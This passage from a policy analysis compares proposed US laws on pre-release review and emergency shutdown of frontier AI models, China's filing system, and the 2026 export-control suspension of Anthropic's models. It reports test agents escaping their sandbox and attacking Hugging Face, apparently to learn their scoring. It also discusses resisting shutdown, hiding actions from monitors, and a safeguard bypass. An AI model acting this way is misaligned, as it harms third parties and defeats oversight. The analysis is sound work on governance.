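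Under the draft, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. In the announcement, Maloy puts the burden of proof on developers, who "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

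The draft's most unusual provision concerns development more than release. CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A growth limit is harder to apply than a hold on a finished model, because the regulator and the company have to agree on how to measure capability. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but they become looser as developers learn to do more with the same resources.

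Most of these duties would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main review would begin around July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. It would give the government time to hire and train evaluators who could keep up with the developers' own staff. But some duties could start earlier, such as handing over existing test results, which the government could receive before it had many evaluators.

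Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the third bill in the comparison, also relies on independent verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a regulator could find it hard to explain why one model was too dangerous and another was acceptable.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

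### China's filing system

China already requires government review of some generative AI services before release. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this criterion broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

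A provider first tests its own system, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the service itself before passing the file to the national office. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit is a sensible protection against a model that passes by refusing everything.

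The regulator had 302 generative services on file at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Apps that only call a model already on file go through a simpler local registration. This growth shows that a large market can develop even when services cannot launch until officials act.

China's review provides limited evidence about frontier risks. Much of the test concerns the content of answers, including political content, which a tester can judge far more quickly than whether a model can break into a bank. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a capable model kept inside a company can avoid the filing.

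### What happens when the deadline passes

The table compares these reviews using the published descriptions of the bills. The entry for silence under the SAFE draft is inferred from the fact that the Commerce Secretary would have to act to block a release.

| Review | Who examines the model | How long | If the government makes no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before other partners get access | The developer is free to release |
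| American AI Security Act | The NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Release goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers, under a new regulator | Until approval | Release stays blocked |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before each internal or external deployment | Release goes ahead if the model meets federal standards |
| China's filing system | The provider, then the internet regulator | Until the regulator accepts the filing | Release stays blocked |

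The American drug regulator uses different defaults for testing and sale. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug in people can usually start 30 days after it files its plans, unless the regulator stops it. To sell the drug, the company has to wait for approval. A small trial exposes few people, so the regulator can let it start without explicit approval. A legislature could make the same distinction between a limited preview of a model and its general release.

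If a developer may release a model whenever the agency misses its review deadline, the developer can use up the review period by giving late or incomplete answers. A legislature can respond by starting the review period only when the agency has everything it needs. But then the agency decides when the file is complete, and an overworked agency can delay the review by asking for more documents.

The review also depends on the agency's budget. Under the American AI Security Act, an NSA with too few testers would miss deadlines, and dangerous models would go out unexamined. Opponents could weaken the review by cutting its funding, without changing the law.

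If access stays closed until the agency responds, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate, but the agency has less reason to hurry. Officials will probably be blamed for approving a harmful model, but seldom for delaying a useful one. The developer may also offer concessions unrelated to safety in order to get an answer, especially where the government is also a customer or has a dispute with the company.

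How long a review should last depends on how quickly testers learn. Take again a model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, whose release would then cost society 100 units. If the model is dangerous, testers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it on each day of testing. Each day of delay costs 0.2. The first day of testing is worth, on average,

0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5,

which is more than its cost. Every day without a discovery makes it less likely that the model is dangerous, so the next day of testing is worth a little less. After *t* such days, the chance that the model is dangerous is

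*p* = (0.1 × 0.95ᵗ) / (0.1 × 0.95ᵗ + 0.9).

Another day of testing is worthwhile while *p* × 0.05 × 100 exceeds 0.2, which means while *p* is above 4 per cent. With these numbers, the testers should stop after 20 days. If the loss from each day of delay is half as large, they should continue for 34 days. A fixed 30-day window is therefore 10 days too long in the first case and 4 days too short in the second.

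The same numbers can be used to choose the default. If the deadline arrives before the agency has started testing, releasing the model means an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, as much as 50 days of delay. Keeping access closed is then better only if the agency can complete a reliable test within 50 days. If the agency has already tested the model for 30 days and found nothing, the chance of danger has fallen to about 2.3 per cent, and only about 12 more days of delay would be justified. It would therefore make sense to open access when the agency has not responded only if the testers have had a certain number of working days with the model.

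The answer changes again if the developer can withdraw the model after release. Suppose it hosts the model itself and would withdraw it after 20 units of harm. The first day of testing is then worth 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 lost by delaying release a day, so on these numbers there should be no hold. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the harm could reach the full 100 units, and the 20 days of testing are again worth the delay.

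## Emergency orders to slow, suspend or withdraw a model

A review before release cannot stop a model that proves dangerous after release, or one that does harm in testing before the review begins. Several bills, including the SAFE AI Act draft with its early emergency powers, would therefore let an official issue an emergency order that immediately slows, restricts or shuts down a model. The official has to decide within days or hours, on whatever evidence exists. A mistaken order disrupts customers who already depend on the model.

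### The breach and the two bills

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the company. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed this the next day.

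On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would grant emergency powers. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The breach helped the sponsors make their case, but both bills were already under way. The printed text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, before the breach became public. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft its sponsors released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

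### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a company with a very capable model but few sales, and probably not one that only published weights. The Secretary would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so coverage could grow or shrink without a new vote in Congress.

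Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The Secretary must also consider requiring a range of milder measures. A company might slow the system's responses, give it less computing power, or disable a single capability. It might also move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which would help a hospital or power company that could not do without it. Under the Act's text, the Secretary could decide not to require this graduated framework, although Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as something the Act would establish. Either way, any emergency order must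 be proportionate to the incident.

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
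- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires harm, so a model that hid a trivial action from a monitor would technically qualify. The proportionality rule would be the main protection against an excessive response.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because it requires a covered incident, and a dangerous capability alone does not count as one. Lieu's office cites the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a reason for the bill, arguing that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because the models were so good at hacking. But if hacking ability was the only problem, the bill's new power would not have been available.

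A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn users where feasible. CISA checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order.

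The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. A company could fix the fault in a week and still have no right to restart its model until the Secretary or the court agreed.

A company that violates the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defies an emergency order. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. Trivial violations and technical defects do not count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them.

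### Would the Act have covered the breach?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the Hugging Face incident, but Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons it might not. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses), and the breach began in a test. The bill also concerns systems that a company offers to others, and the model involved was reportedly unreleased.

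The testing exception arguably would not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were plainly not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "other structured testing" is a separate phrase with no such requirement, and that the agents were still taking part in the test when they attacked. A court could accept either reading.

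The accounts also differ on which model was involved. Lieu's office names GPT-5.6 Sol, which became publicly available on 9 July, while Broadband Breakfast cites a Roll Call report that refers to an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was the model involved, the objection about unreleased models is much weaker, although the testing exception remains.

Congress could fix this better by narrowing the exception than by deleting it. A narrower exception would protect whatever stays inside the test environment and stop applying when the model reaches somebody else's computers. Deleting the exception would give developers a reason to test less, because testers often try to make a model resist shutdown or deceive its monitors, and each success would become a covered incident.

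An emergency order could have restricted only what OpenAI did after this attack. However well the power was worded, an order would have come too late to stop the attack itself, which ended at least a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI would then have had until 4 August to report it under the 15-day rule.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a biological, cyber or other weapon, carrying out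 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The harm threshold is much higher than the Kill Switch Act's, but the harm need not have happened yet. The power also applies to more companies, because it covers any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The Secretary can order restrictions on particular people, purposes or means of access, and can make a restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. A developer might have to keep a hacking function away from unverified customers until it repairs a classifier. The order also binds affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer violate it, which could include a cloud reseller. By default, it extends to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs and to modified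 versions of the model, so a company could not escape the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

The power has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if a new finding on current facts supports it, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

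Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on day 0 and waits until day 10, the deadline, to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide by day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the Secretary never decides, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the restriction ends on day 45 and cannot be imposed again on the same facts. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the model stays switched off if officials never decide.

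Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. If a developer applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The safeguards are weakest in the first 45 days. The Secretary can choose the officer who runs the hearing, and until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. As the bill is worded, a Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it in court on other grounds. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

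This power fits the Hugging Face breach better than the Kill Switch Act does. It covers internal use, has no exception for testing, and includes cyberattacks by agents acting alone among the listed dangers. But the Secretary would have had to argue that OpenAI's next tests carried a real and imminent risk of far greater harm than the breach caused. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A narrow order might have suspended similar tests until OpenAI improved its isolation, but OpenAI would have had grounds to contest it.

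The government would at least learn of incidents sooner. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which in this case would have meant by 23 July. It also objects that the government would learn about many incidents, since three of the four reportable kinds require no harm, but could act only on large ones. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, similarly wants the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such a power, an official who sees a moderate problem must either exaggerate it or wait for it to grow.

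The official also needs good advice. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on emergency orders, though the Secretary could overrule that advice. The Under Secretary's office could easily miss a warning because it would have so much other work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists licensing auditors and reviewing developers' reports among the office's other duties, with the necessary rules due within 180 days.

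The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the emergency order as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill applies this limit even to the President. The limit is meant to prevent improvised restrictions, but it depends on the stated reason, so an official who cited trade or foreign policy instead could argue that it did not apply.

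Trahan has since begun revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The known changes concern state law, incident reporting and AI systems that help to build their successors. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the revised text a week later, so the terms of the emergency order could still change. Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.

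### Anthropic's draft and the case for a judge

In autumn 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill that would give the final decision to a court rather than officials. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a report by Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, DC to halt a model, even if it thought the danger imminent. No other agency could suspend the model at all.

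According to Baker Botts, the judge could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that journalists considered these standards high. The standards are high, but the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers. It lists more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons, but the most important difference is who gives the order.

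Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic emphasises that the draft lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The company would benefit from making the government's task harder, and it had recently been subject to an order itself. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* reports that the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models from 12 to 30 June, while the company was suing the government over a separate Pentagon decision.

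That history also supports the argument for requiring a judge's approval. A judge has no military contract to negotiate with the company and must hear evidence before the model is taken offline. Having to persuade a judge would also discourage officials from acting on a rumour.

The main argument for having an official, rather than a judge, issue the order is speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and an agency with technical staff may understand such an attack faster than a judge who must first learn what an AI agent is. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but press accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic's draft would allow this. The Kill Switch Act's supporters also want the government's authority settled before a crisis, so that nobody has to search for a suitable law during one.

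Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose officials suspect that a running model is dangerous, and such suspicions are right one time in five. A dangerous model does 20 units of harm a day, and a needless shutdown costs 2 units a day. Any order that a judge does not lift lasts until day 45. A judge takes three days to decide, always stops a dangerous model, and catches three-quarters of the officials' mistakes. If officials act alone and at once, the only expected loss comes from needless shutdowns:

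0.8 × 45 × 2 = 72.

If they must persuade the judge first, a dangerous model runs for three more days, but most mistaken requests fail:

0.2 × 3 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 42 × 2 = 28.8.

If they can act at once and the judge reviews the order three days later, the loss is

0.8 × 3 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 42 × 2 = 21.6.

The combination is best because it stops a dangerous model immediately and ends most mistakes quickly. Three-quarters is a generous estimate of how many mistakes a judge would catch in a technical dispute, but going to the judge first would still be better than letting officials act alone if the judge caught only one in nine. Letting officials act alone becomes the better of those two routes if a dangerous model does more than 92 units of harm a day, because the three-day wait for a judge would then do more harm than the judge's review prevents.

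None of the three proposals provides this combination. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because a company could go to the appeals court on the first day, but the Act sets no deadline for the court. The FRONTIER Act requires the court to set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, but for most claims the company must wait for a final order before suing. Congress could combine the approaches by making an official's order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

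### Would a company obey?

A large developer might be able to afford the maximum fine of $20 million a day. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about that figure. The Business Times had put annual recurring revenue above $40 billion in August. Both figures project current sales over a year, so they are rough guides to OpenAI's income. They imply daily revenue of about $192 million or $110 million, so the maximum fine would be about 10 or 18 per cent of a day's revenue.

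The fine deters a company only if defiance would earn it less than the fine. Suppose an order covers a model that brings in half of OpenAI's revenue, and the company keeps 40 per cent of that money after paying to run the model. These shares are invented. On the higher revenue figure, keeping the model running is worth

0.5 × 0.4 × $192 million ≈ $38 million a day,

almost twice the maximum fine. On the lower figure it is worth about $22 million, which is close to the fine. Obeying would cost less if customers moved to one of the company's older models, and the fine might then be enough. An order that disabled one function would usually cost less still, so partial orders are easier to enforce with fines.

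The same fine would be a much heavier burden for a smaller company. A developer just reaching the Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, and the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that. A penalty set as a share of revenue would affect large and small companies more evenly. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty is lower, at up to $10 million a day for each violation, but people who wilfully defy an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, and a company cannot take on that punishment for an executive.

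Both bills also let the government ask a court to enforce an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, once the government shows that a company has violated an order or is about to, the judge must require compliance, and the company cannot challenge the validity of a final order in that case. If the company still refused, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could keep raising the fines until it complied. A company determined to resist would end up before a judge under any of the three proposals. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could keep running until the judge ruled, while under the two House bills the company would already be breaking the law.

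## Export controls and other laws written for different purposes

In June 2026, no American law gave an official clear power to suspend an AI model for being dangerous. The Commerce Department suspended two models anyway, using export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The Pentagon had already used procurement law against the same developer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later opened an inquiry under consumer-protection law. Officials can use these laws immediately, but Congress wrote them for other problems, and they fit AI models poorly.

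### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted.

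Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

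Americans were still legally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed online.

Business customers would have had trouble applying the rule too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies use models through internal tools and automated agents. Such a company would have had to work out which foreign employees' requests went to Fable 5, including requests its software sent without anyone choosing the model.

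### What the bypass showed

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities. A foreign intelligence service that got past those safeguards would have had a hacking tool that Anthropic considered unsafe for general release. The law firm Mayer Brown criticizes the legal reasoning but accepts, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that public reports gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. The administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

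Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for such assessments.

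In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the standard. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Someone had asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic argued that nobody can currently make a model immune to narrow bypasses, and that if one were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, developers could release almost no models.

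By 30 June, Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, blocking foreigners' access to Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from them.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and badly wanted its product back, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. It also reports that CAISI's researchers examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it acted. The eventual repair was also small. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases,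 though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On the public evidence, a temporary restriction on Fable 5's cybersecurity functions would have dealt with the problem while letting most users keep the model.

### The return, and what Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Bove says over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, but the government knew who would be using it. OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 the same day.

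Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's talks with the government had produced "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

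In its announcement, Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the testing;
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and share the repairs for testing;
- to supply teams and computing power for joint security research;
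- to help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, and the company did not describe any of them as a condition of getting its models back. But Lutnick's second letter mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" just before it relaxed the controls. Although Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any authority for compulsory review before release four weeks earlier, losing its best models for 18 days gave Anthropic a strong reason to volunteer for review.

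### When using a model counts as exporting it

Most export controls work through published lists. A company looks up its product, checks which countries it needs a licence to export to, and applies for one. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. Kessler told the committee that such letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application would get, and that this one had no interagency review.

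Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. He applied it to foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

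The restriction on foreigners inside the country comes from a rule on "deemed exports". A foreign engineer who studies a secret design in California can take the knowledge home, so the regulations treat showing her the design as an export to her country. The rule makes sense for blueprints and source code, but whether it covers a chat with an AI model is less clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and that someone using Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its weights, architecture or code.

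The department's past positions favour the same reading. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Companies have relied on them since. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the bureau regulate remote access. The act would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

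Commerce could reply that access gives away more than answers, because a foreign laboratory can use it for distillation (training its own model on the replies). Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer counts as controlled technology if somebody needs the information in it to develop a controlled item. That might justify restricting some answers, but Lutnick restricted both models as a whole.

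Commerce seems to have the weaker argument, but a court might never have settled it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions under it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that people normally use to sue federal agencies. A company therefore cannot win simply by showing that the department ignored evidence or gave no good reason. It can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but judges interpret the second claim narrowly. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, which left little for a judge to block.

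### The suspension as a limit on deployment

| Feature | The June 2026 suspension |
|---|---|
| Holder | The Commerce Secretary, without other departments' approval |
| Trigger | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published test for AI models |
| Scope | Two entire models, for foreign nationals in law and for everyone in practice |
| Default rule | Access stays closed until Commerce acts |
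| Duration | "Until further notice", which turned out to be 18 days |
| End | Another letter from the Secretary, on unpublished criteria |

The suspension took effect within hours, faster than most of the proposed American laws would allow. Anthropic could reverse it completely because it still controlled access to both models.

The worst part of the order was its scope. As written, it would have barred a Canadian doctor from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. In practice, it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find flaws before attackers did. Axios notes that allied countries also lost some of their cybersecurity capability.

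Nobody outside the government could tell what would end the suspension. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the criteria for ending it, the evidence, the legal basis and the name of whoever would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced bills on emergency powers the following month.

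Anthropic has since proposed a scale for how serious a bypass is, which could serve as a published criterion. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the Amazon bypass would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. A government could set a score above which it may act and below which it must lift a restriction, though it would want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

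### The supply-chain-risk designation

Three months before the suspension, the Pentagon had used a different law to punish Anthropic for restricting its model's uses. In that case, the government wanted the developer to allow more uses.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the company's court filing, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Amodei accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

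On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing even non-military business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

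The government's position in court was much narrower than the announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, its lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work. They said the designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military system. The announcement could still do more damage than the law allowed, because a cautious contractor who heard only the announcement might have dropped Anthropic.

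The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It has won one case and so far lost the other.

In California, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under the first statute in March and struck it down in August. In her order, she called the government's evidence "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

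The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, heard the challenge under the second statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, and on 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one.

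Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the contract allowed. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the statute turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had not meant the statute to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions it has told its customer about.

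The majority has a point that an army needs to know its software will work. But almost every software company decides what its product will and won't do, and Anthropic argues that under the majority's reading, the statute could apply to nearly any government contractor. A law against hidden sabotage would then also punish a safety restriction that the buyer knew about from the start.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, although the judges plainly disagree about whether the government was retaliating. The September ruling covers the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it, and does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse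 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December.

### The Defense Production Act and purchasing terms

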